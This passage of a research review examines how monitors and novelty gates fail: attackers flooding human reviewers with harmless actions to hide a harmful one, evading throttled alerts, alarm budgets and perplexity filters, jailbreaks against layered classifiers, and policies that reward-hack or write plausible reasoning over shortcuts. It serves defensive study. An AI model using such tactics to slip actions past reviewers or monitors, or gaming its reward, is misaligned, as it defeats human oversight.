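Safety is highest when only some actions are escalated, because each extra review makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. Checking an action that is almost certainly harmless prevents little harm and uses up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous actions. The miss rates are high partly because Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

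An attacker can use this decline by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 reviews and a cautious guard escalates 88% of routine actions. If the attacker submits 50 harmless actions first, the reviewer sees 44 of them, and the harmful action is the 45th review. That is 20 reviews beyond capacity, so the reviewer misses it with probability 20 × 0.02, or 40%.

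A guard that escalates only 26% of routine actions sends the reviewer about 13 of the 50 fillers, and the attack fails. The attacker needs about 100 fillers before the success rate starts to rise, and about 250 to reach the maximum of 80%. These figures assume that the guard escalates the harmful action. Escalating fewer routine actions requires a higher risk threshold, which makes it easier to disguise a harmful action as one that needs no review.

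Turan acknowledges that the peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. With C = 25, the curve gives an average reliability of 87% over 50 reviews, close to the 83% and 86% in the experiment with volunteers. This match is weak support for the curve, because the experimental figures cover whole sessions and don't show whether participants missed more real alarms towards the end. The model also leaves out recovery after a break and the possibility that a reviewer notices the flood and becomes more careful.

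### Throttling and grouping

The simplest defence is to limit how many alerts reach the operator. Tedesco and Aickelin use a token bucket, which gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each alert uses up a token, and the system discards alerts that arrive when the bucket is empty. In their test on a recorded attack, a bucket that gained one token a second and held up to ten cut the number of alerts over 80 seconds from 300,299 to 109, and doubling the size of the attack would barely change how many got through.

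The limit also discards genuine alerts. During that flood, the detector raised about 3,750 alerts for every token, so a genuine alert of the same kind would have had roughly a one in 3,750 chance of getting through. An attacker who keeps the bucket empty can therefore use the limit to hide an attack.

*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) refines this method with an attack graph, a map of how an intruder could move from one vulnerability to the next. Each step gets its own bucket, so flooding one step doesn't suppress alerts about another. In their test, the number of alerts fell from 300,741 to 696. The test measured only volume and speed, not whether the operator would still see a real attack hidden in the flood. The method also depends on knowing the possible attacks in advance, whereas a novelty detector is meant to catch inputs that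 nobody listed. If the detector produces only a score, there is no obvious way to sort its alarms into separate buckets.

Grouping alerts loses less information than discarding them. The system shows one alert with a count, say 5,000, and can also store the time of each occurrence. Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that this would reduce 472 megabytes of alerts to less than one megabyte. But an operator who opens the first alert in a group may assume the other 4,999 are the same. An attacker can exploit this by making the real attack resemble the flood closely enough to be grouped with it.

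Grouping can also remove details that investigators need. The Illinois monitor combined alerts about network scans without recording which machines the attacker had scanned, and only 52% of alerts in the later period identified a target. Yang and colleagues recovered missing addresses from connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from 18,115 to 69,356. They could do this only because the centre hadn't yet deleted the logs, which it keeps for two years.

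### Random review and alarm budgets

When staff can't check every alarm, they usually start with the most serious. An attacker who knows the order can choose an attack whose alarms always rank near the bottom. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes choosing alarms partly at random. It models the choice as a game in which the attacker knows the defender's strategy and which alarms are waiting, but not which ones the defender will pick next. Each side repeatedly learns the best response to the other's strategies.

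They simulated the game with alarms from Suricata, another signature-based detector. The defender could investigate about 1,000 alarms every half hour, while ordinary users caused about 92,000. The learned strategy did about 50% better than dividing the effort equally among alarm types. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. Misjudging the attacker's resources worsened the result by only about 5%.

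Tong and colleagues assume that false alarms come from ordinary users at known rates. An attacker who can trigger more false alarms reduces the chance that the defender will check any particular alarm. If a reviewer picks 100 of 1,000 alarms at random, each has a 10% chance of review. Adding 9,000 false alarms reduces that to 1%. Reserving some review effort for each type of alarm limits this effect, but only if the attacker can't flood the type that the real attack will trigger.

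A designer can also set an alarm budget, as in the robot system that lets a supervisor choose to intervene in 1% of time steps. A budget protects the supervisor's time, but an attacker can fill it with harmless inputs. Suppose a gate sends a person the 50 inputs with the highest novelty scores each day, and a dangerous input would normally rank tenth. If the attacker adds 50 harmless inputs with higher scores, the dangerous one drops to 60th and nobody sees it.

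Giving each user or sensor a separate budget stops one source from taking up all the reviewers' attention. False addresses like those Stick used would defeat this if new identities can be created freely, and an attacker with thousands of accounts could send a few strange inputs from each. The designer also has to decide whether the gate accepts or blocks further inputs from a source that has used up its budget, and an attacker can exploit either choice.

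### Automatic triage

Software can deal with some alarms before a person sees them. At the Illinois centre, automatic blocking handled 45% of alerts in the later period, which still left almost 14,000 a day. About 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, some from security companies the centre had hired to test its defences. If such a system relies on the source address, an attacker who can forge addresses may be able to get an innocent party blocked.

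The triage software can also make the same mistakes as the detector. In Turan's tests, the guard had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to catch every dangerous one, and a stronger language model helped only a little. The guard would do better on easier cases, but an attacker can look for the hard ones.

Suppose triage software removes 99% of the false alarms in the example at the start of this section and 10% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and nine real ones remain, so the share of real alarms rises from 0.1% to about 8%. This is a large improvement if the real alarms it removes are a random tenth. But an attacker who finds out which alarms the software dismisses can make sure that every attack raises one of those.

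Staff can check a random sample of dismissed alarms, but this finds missed attacks slowly because so few of those alarms are real. In this example, the software dismisses about 9,900 alarms a day, of which one is real. A person who checks 100 of them a day would find a real attack about once every 100 days.

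## Novelty gates under optimisation pressure

A search for good options can get a harmful one past a novelty gate even when nobody intends an attack, as in the planning and molecule design examples in the first section. The same can happen when a language model drafts hundreds of answers and returns the one with the best score. In each case, a learned objective scores the candidates, and the gate discards those too unfamiliar for their scores to be reliable.

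The argument that such a gate will fail has four premises:

1. The detector has blind spots, meaning bad candidates that it accepts.
2. The objective overrates some of the candidates in those blind spots.
3. The search covers enough candidates to reach one of them.
4. Selection favours that candidate over the good ones.

Earlier sections described blind spots in nearly every detector that researchers attacked. It is less certain that these blind spots contain overrated candidates, that a search reaches those candidates, and that it then ranks them above good ones.

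### How a small miss rate adds up

Suppose a detector misses 1% of bad candidates, and a search produces 500 of them independently. The chance that the detector catches all 500 is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.3%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the detector could miss only about one bad candidate in 50,000.

The chance that a bad candidate passes the gate depends on the number of bad candidates, not the total number searched. If one candidate in 100 is bad, a planner that compares 1,000 plans will consider about ten bad ones, and the chance that at least one passes is 9.6%.

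Candidates are also rarely independent, since search programs produce many near-copies. If the 500 bad candidates form ten groups of 50, and the detector accepts or rejects each group as a whole, the chance that at least one passes is again 9.6%. Failures are less frequent than they would be with independent candidates, but each one lets through at least 50 bad candidates, so the average number that pass is still five.

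A novelty gate can also guide the search towards bad candidates that the gate misses. An evolutionary program keeps the candidates that pass, varies them and discards the rest. Once one bad candidate has passed, many of its variants probably will too, so after a few generations the miss rate may be far above the 1% that the designer measured on random candidates.

### When selection favours errors

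Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and both are independent standard normal variables. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has an average score of about 4.6, half of which is error. Its true value is therefore overestimated, but is still on average 2.3 standard deviations above that of a typical candidate.

The result is much worse if a few errors are huge, as in the first section's example, where one candidate in 1,000 has a greatly inflated prediction. A search that reaches such a candidate will nearly always select it, even if its true value is only average. Selection does the most harm when the largest errors exceed the differences between good candidates.

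Moderate errors can still change which candidate wins. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is an irrelevant feature that the training data happened to reward. With α = 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.74 and loses to a less acceptable answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1, which scores 0.76.

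Large errors are a familiar problem in offline optimisation, where engineers have a set of tested designs and can't test more during the search. They fit a surrogate, a model that predicts a design's value, and look for the design with the highest prediction. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call it "objective hacking" when the search exploits the surrogate's mistakes in regions without data. According to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), the errors compound as the search moves further from the tested designs.

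As a one-dimensional example, suppose the true value of design x is 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2, and the tested designs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is 3x + 1/6, which is within 0.17 of the true value in that range. The novelty gate accepts designs up to some limit on x.

| Largest x the gate accepts | Predicted value of the chosen design | True value |
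|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 30.2 | −60 |

The prediction keeps rising, so the search always ends at the gate's limit. A strict gate sacrifices some improvement, while a loose one lets through a disastrous design. The engineer can't work out which limit to choose from the surrogate's accuracy on the tested designs.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses theory to identify the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error, and to show that accurate prediction is not enough. One remedy is to train the surrogate to rank designs rather than predict their values. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) reports that this outperformed twenty existing methods. But a ranking can also fail far from the data. The straight line, for example,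 wrongly places x = 4 above x = 2.

### Whether overrated candidates look novel

A novelty gate can keep working under selection if the detector flags the candidates that the objective overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model, trained to estimate quality, picks one. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. They then used this network's error on a new answer as the novelty score and subtracted it from the reward.

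The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen answer was correct.

| Problems | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus novelty, N = 512 | Least novel answer, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

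When the reward model alone picked the answer, generating more answers eventually made the choice worse, especially on BigBench-Hard. The novelty penalty prevented much of this decline. On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked best.

Part of the benefit may come from checking the format. In one example, a wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward but 996th after the penalty, and Yu and colleagues think the detector probably reacted to the answer not following the required format. If an optimiser learned the format, the detector could no longer use this sign to catch its wrong answers.

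The choice of features also mattered. When the small network had to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on school mathematics at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger network that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers more accurately.

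Training a language model to raise its reward applies more pressure than choosing among 512 samples, because each round of training changes which answers the model writes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared answers before and after such training and used GPT-4 to label the ones that exploited the reward. Across four language models and 15 data sets, these had unusually large Mahalanobis distances from the earlier answers in the features of a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. They didn't stand out in the features of a standard reward model, so a detector built on those features could miss the answers that the reward overrates.

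Miao and colleagues then penalised the distance during training. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred one model's answers when it was trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons, preferred its answers when it was trained without the penalty in 16%, and judged the rest ties. They also use the share of outliers to measure how much a model exploits its reward. That measure becomes less informative once training penalises the same distance, because a low value may only mean that the model has learned to keep the distance small.

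### Detecting a policy that exploits its reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether a detector can recognise a whole policy that has gone wrong. In one of their simulations, a policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised both average speed and average journey time.

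The detectors compared each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. The detectors in the first two columns average the difference over a run, using two standard measures of distance between distributions, and the one in the last column uses the range of the difference.

| Task | AUROC, mean Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
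|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, acceleration or lane changes underweighted | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed rewarded instead of journey time | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic policy, political cost ignored | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector had an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and the AUROC for the epidemic task, for example, is based on just 42 pairs. Even with more data, the detector couldn't tell improvement from exploitation by how much a policy differs from the trusted one, because the trusted policy is only moderately good and a better policy would differ from it too.

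Pan and colleagues suggest adding detectors to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy will then optimise against them. They therefore want detectors that withstand adversarial attack. They didn't train policies against the detectors in their experiments.

Later detectors cover more kinds of exploitation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) tested a set of them on 15,247 training episodes. The paper reported that they caught 81.7% of cases and that 78.4% of their flags were correct. At that miss rate, there is an 87% chance that at least one of ten independent cases would go undetected.

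Some exploitation barely changes the overall distribution of a model's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a flattering tone, which can raise the reward. Researchers have therefore begun to look for signs of exploitation in a model's internal activity. Such signs are also needed when a model reaches its answer by a shortcut but writes out plausible reasoning, a problem that *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) addresses.

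### How much search it takes

Experiments on game-playing agents show that a search can easily find situations that a strong agent handles badly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed policies for simulated humanoid robots. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, but they rewarded the opponents only for winning, not for confusing the fixed policies.

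In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. A blocker trained to beat this runner won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions, after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner. When the runner could not see this blocker's position, it won 99% of games, so the blocker's posture was causing the runner's mistakes.

Most victims could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that no search had selected. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shoot-outs.

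Gleave and colleagues also fitted a density model to the victims' internal activations. The trained opponents produced the least probable activations, so a novelty gate might have flagged them. But random opponents, most of them harmless, produced activations almost as improbable, and in humanoid sumo so did other normal opponents. The training also did nothing to keep novelty low. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) describes one way to do this, by limiting how far the opponent's behaviour departs from normal. It proves that this also limits how much the situations the victim meets can change.

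Greater skill doesn't remove these weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversarial program tricked KataGo into ending games too early. A simple rule against premature passing stopped that attack completely, but they then found another. The second program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group.

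KataGo typically predicted its own victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. A gate triggered by low confidence would have requested help too late.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives results for new opponents trained against each defence. The victim is harder to beat when it searches more positions per move.

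| Victim | Victim's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, relative to victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

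The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the victim searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed opponent takes little compute, and suggest that training against enough different attacks might work.

These studies tested ways of training the players, not novelty gates, but they show how a gate could fail. KataGo had trained on many circular groups by the time new versions of the attack beat it. A detector trained on the same games might have accepted those positions as familiar, even though KataGo still misjudged them.

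More recent searches have found weaknesses that look even less strange. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an opponent that wasn't allowed to simply sabotage the game. The agent had learned to assume that players move around each other clockwise, an assumption that an ordinary newcomer might break by accident.

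### An agent that asks for help

An agent can use its novelty score to decide when to ask a person for help, as the robots in the first section do. How well this works depends on how the inputs are chosen.

If inputs aren't chosen to fool a novelty detector, its miss rate on similar past inputs is a fair guide to how often it will miss new ones. At a 1% miss rate, an agent that meets 500 dangerous situations over its lifetime will miss about five, but those five won't have been selected as the ones where a mistake would be worst.

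A novelty detector's average performance no longer applies if another party picks the inputs, because that party can evade the detector or flood the agent with strange inputs.

When an agent's own planning picks the plans that a novelty gate checks, the chance of carrying out a bad plan depends on what the agent does after the gate flags one. Suppose 500 bad plans all outscore every good one, and the gate has an independent 1% chance of missing each bad plan. An agent that discards flagged plans and moves on to the next best will carry out a bad plan with probability 99.3%. If the agent instead checks only its top plan, and stops to ask when the gate flags it, the probability is 1%.

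The cautious agent in this example asks for help 99% of the time, which is tiresome for the person but shows that the objective is unreliable. The protection disappears if the person just tells the agent to try something else each time. The 1% figure also depends on the assumption that the top plan is no more likely than any other to fall in a blind spot. Training the planner to avoid interruptions could unintentionally break this assumption, because plans that the gate accepts would get more reward.

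A novelty gate for plans must score the states a plan would lead to, not just the current one. A robot that scores only its current camera image may not ask for help until it has driven onto thin ice.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) is a theoretical study of when asking a mentor for help can prevent irreversible mistakes. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. Small risks compound, so an agent that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The goal is for the agent to become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

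*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a rule much like a novelty gate. The agent acts alone if the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The theory allows an adversary to choose the environment, but it depends on the measure of distance, because the mentor's answer in one state has to carry over to states that count as close. Closeness between learned features may not ensure this, because of the feature collapse that SNGP is designed to prevent.

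### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the novelty score with a worst case. Their agent starts with a set of world-models, which predict the results of its actions, and updates each model's probability as it gains experience. It then works as follows:

1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
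2. Find each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would achieve.
4. Let the mentor choose the next action if that result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst case is zero.

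Suppose the agent considers three world-models and two plans, with these expected rewards:

| World-model | Probability | Untried plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Worst case | | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised the average would choose the untried plan, while the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar one.

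This blocks the second premise of the selection argument. As long as the true world is among the models the agent considers, a plan's worst-case value can't exceed its true value, so the agent can't overrate any plan, whether it compares 500 or a billion. By contrast, a detector with a 1% miss rate has a separate chance to fail on every bad candidate.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's in the long run, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that if an event has never happened before and belongs to a class of limited complexity, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause the event, even if they don't know how to describe it. The mentor may still cause the event, and the result doesn't protect against repeats of harms that have already occurred.

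These guarantees assume that the true environment is in the agent's countable set of world-models and has a positive prior probability, that the mentor's policy is in a similar set, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The first assumption is mild if the set contains every computable environment, but then the calculations are intractable. A practical agent might instead use five neural networks as its world-models. None would match the real world exactly, and all five might overrate the same plan, in which case the selection argument applies again.

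Pessimism can also strengthen a common safeguard that penalises an agent during training for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the probability the imitator assigns to the agent's behaviour. An ordinary imitator can't reliably rule out actions the person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, the penalty for taking it is only ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward outweighs.

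*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes an imitator that, with high probability, never assigns any behaviour a higher probability than the person has of doing it. It assigns the leftover probability to asking for help. An action the person would never take then gets zero probability and an infinite penalty, which no reward can offset. At the time, the only imitator proven to have this property was a theoretical design by Cohen and colleagues.

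## Whether an attackable detector still adds safety

A detector that a skilled attacker can evade may still be worth running, because most dangerous inputs don't come from skilled attackers. Bad weather and worn sensors produce unfamiliar inputs regardless of how the detector works, and many attackers copy a published attack without adapting it. Evading the detector still takes skilled attackers time, and their failed attempts leave records. This is the case for defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail.

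The case against keeping the detector is that it may fail on the same inputs as the other safeguards, and an attacker may be able to target them all at once. Operators who trust the detector may also relax other safeguards, and attackers can poison or flood the detector.

### Marginal value

A safeguard's marginal value is the harm it stops that the other safeguards would let through, minus the harm it causes. A detector's miss rate is a poor measure of this. Suppose the other safeguards let through 5 of 100 attacks. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 stops no additional attacks if it misses those 5, while one that catches only 40 stops 2 more if its 40 include 2 of the 5.

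The table shows a made-up year in which 1,000 dangerous inputs reach a system.

| Source | Dangerous inputs | Other safeguards let through | Detector stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural novelty | 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Copied attacks | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| Attacks adapted to the detector | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The detector stops 36 of the 68 inputs that would otherwise get through, but it never stops an adaptive attack. If every input does the same harm, the detector roughly halves the total harm. If an adaptive attack does 100 times as much harm as the others, the detector reduces the total by only about 6%. People who worry about accidents and people who worry about determined attackers could therefore disagree about whether to keep the detector, even if they agree on every number in the table.

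False alarms do harm too. If the system also receives a million harmless inputs a year and the detector flags 1% of them, that is 10,000 false alarms. Assuming all dangerous inputs are equally harmful, the detector is worth running only if the average false alarm does less than 0.36% as much harm as a dangerous input.

The table omits the evidence that failed attacks leave behind. An attacker who needs 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of raising an alarm that somebody investigates, has a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. Practising on a substitute model avoids much of this risk. Evasion can also make an attack less useful. Khilar's hidden campaigns kept at most 42% of the detectable campaign's benefit.

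### Combining two layers

Suppose a system blocks an input if either of two layers flags it, and the first layer misses 10% of attacks while the second misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of attacks get past both. If the first layer also misses every attack that the second misses, 5% get past both, and the first layer adds no protection.

Between these cases, the share of attacks that both layers miss is

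ab + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 2.5%, five times the figure for independent layers.

A few skilled attackers are enough to make the two layers' misses strongly correlated. Suppose 4% of attacks come from people who can defeat both layers, and the layers miss independently on the other 96%, the ordinary attacks. If the layers miss 10% and 5% of attacks overall, they must miss about 6.3% and 1.0% of the ordinary ones. Together they then miss 4.1% of all attacks, nearly all of them from the skilled group. An engineer who tested only ordinary attacks would find that the layers miss independently, with a combined miss rate below 0.1%.

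Combining layers also changes the number of false alarms. The table assumes independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each layer.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker layer alone | 10% | 1% |
| Better layer alone | 5% | 1% |
| Block if either layer flags | 0.5% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both layers flag | 14.5% | 0.01% |

With a million harmless inputs a day, blocking every input that either layer flags causes 9,900 more false alarms than using the better layer alone. A fair comparison should hold the false-alarm rate constant, because the better layer might also catch more attacks if its designer lowered its threshold until its false-alarm rate also reached 1.99%.

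### One attack on every layer

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. They combined three detectors of altered images, each designed by different researchers. Two were neural networks trained to recognise attacked images, one from the image and the other from the classifier's inner layers. The third was the feature-density detector that Carlini and Wagner had already defeated. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

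The attacker needs only one objective to defeat all three detectors. He et al. took the highest of the three detectors' scores and treated "detected" as one more class that the image had to avoid. Fooling the CIFAR-10 classifier took an average change of 0.11 in Euclidean distance without any detector and 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, even the larger change is less than one brightness level per value.

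To find out why the combination helped so little, they made images that evaded one detector and tried them on the others.

| Images made to evade | Also evade the image network | Also evade the inner-layer network | Also evade the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The density detector adds almost nothing against someone who attacks either network, since it catches only 4% to 8% of those images. But the networks add a lot against someone who attacks only the density detector. How much each detector adds therefore depends on which ones the attacker knows about, and each added little once the attacker knew about all three.

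Layers designed to complement each other did little better. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the predictions disagree. It was 99.74% accurate against attackers who didn't know about it. On MNIST, attackers who did know about it always succeeded. Reducing the colours alone raised the change they had to make to an image from 1.38 to 3.86, and the full detector raised it only to 4.76.

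The measured distances are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, so the defences may be weaker than they look. On CIFAR-10, the attack used a change of 0.60 against the full detector and 0.95 against colour reduction alone, which made the detector appear weaker than one of its parts. But an image that passes the full check gets nearly the same prediction in all versions, so it should usually defeat colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction probably missed the smallest changes.

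A larger set of defences might do better. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images transformed differently, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. It reports that no two or three transformations work against every kind of attack, but that in a larger and more varied set, some can work where others fail. This is a good reason to expect protection against a range of existing attacks, but a weaker one to expect it against an attacker who optimises against all the classifiers together, as He and colleagues did with three detectors.

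### Perplexity filters

Attacks on language models show what happens when attackers adapt to a novelty detector over several years. Early automated attacks added strings of gibberish that made a model answer requests it should refuse. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, much as a density model rejects improbable images.

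In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), perplexity filters caught every gibberish attack but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. The paper warned that an attacker could search for prompts with low perplexity.

*AutoDAN* (2023) got past the perplexity filter within weeks. Its attack text reads fluently and has a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for more than 20,000 real users' prompts, so the filter rated it as more familiar than most of them. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

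Later papers also suggest that perplexity filters catch gibberish but miss fluent attacks. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled about 1,040 prompts from each of four attack methods and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. This left only 213 prompts from the method that writes gibberish, but at least 1,038 from each of the three that write fluent text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's language model, predicts that the filter will work only on attacks that people can't read. It also says that one threshold may not suit every topic, but that the filter needs little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities it uses.

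A perplexity filter adds some protection if people still send gibberish attacks that the other safeguards miss. It does little to make attacks harder for people who can use a fluent method instead. Switching may help them, since *AutoDAN* suggests that readable attacks developed on a few examples are more likely than gibberish ones to work on new requests.

### Layered classifiers for language models

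Some AI companies now protect language models with several classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, whose classifiers are trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers detect known kinds of harm rather than novelty, so they provide evidence about layering but not about novelty scores.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four versions by paying people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

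| System | High-risk flaws found | Test queries | Harmless and other traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

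Replacing two separate classifiers with one that read the whole exchange roughly halved the rate of flaws. A jailbreak could hide its purpose from both separate classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces and having the model answer in coded language. The single classifier could connect the request to the answer, and this access to the full exchange mattered more than the number of layers.

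The last system in the table starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity as the model writes. Out of every million exchanges in real traffic, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to a separate classifier, and the system refused 500 (0.05%). The probe can be sensitive because its false alarms go to another program instead of causing a refusal or taking up a person's time. However, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the second classifier.

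Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's errors correlated less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and one small classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, at the same false-alarm rate. This supports choosing layers that use different signals. However, the recorded attacks weren't aimed at these combinations. The researchers also used the test data to choose each layer's weight, but this probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

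The human tests are better evidence about adaptive attackers, but they found few flaws. The final system had one flaw in about 1,736 hours of testing, while the original pair of classifiers had 13 in a larger test. If both systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the final system's favour about 15% of the time, so its advantage is plausible but not certain. Experts outside the paid programme also used automated tools and considerable effort to find jailbreaks for the third system that worked on all the questions.

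Finding the flaw in the final system took 30 hours. That delay protects against people who would give up sooner, but only until somebody shares a working attack. If 1,000 people use an attack that took 30 hours to find, the search took less than two minutes per user on average. Delay therefore helps most when defenders notice and block the attack before it spreads.

Evading the classifiers can also make the language model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the model got 74.2% of difficult multiple-choice science questions right without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who can choose between jailbreaks will pick the one that harms the answers less, and the researchers expect attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's abilities.

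Google DeepMind has also tested probes for detecting attempts to misuse a model for hacking. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tested. A 1% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

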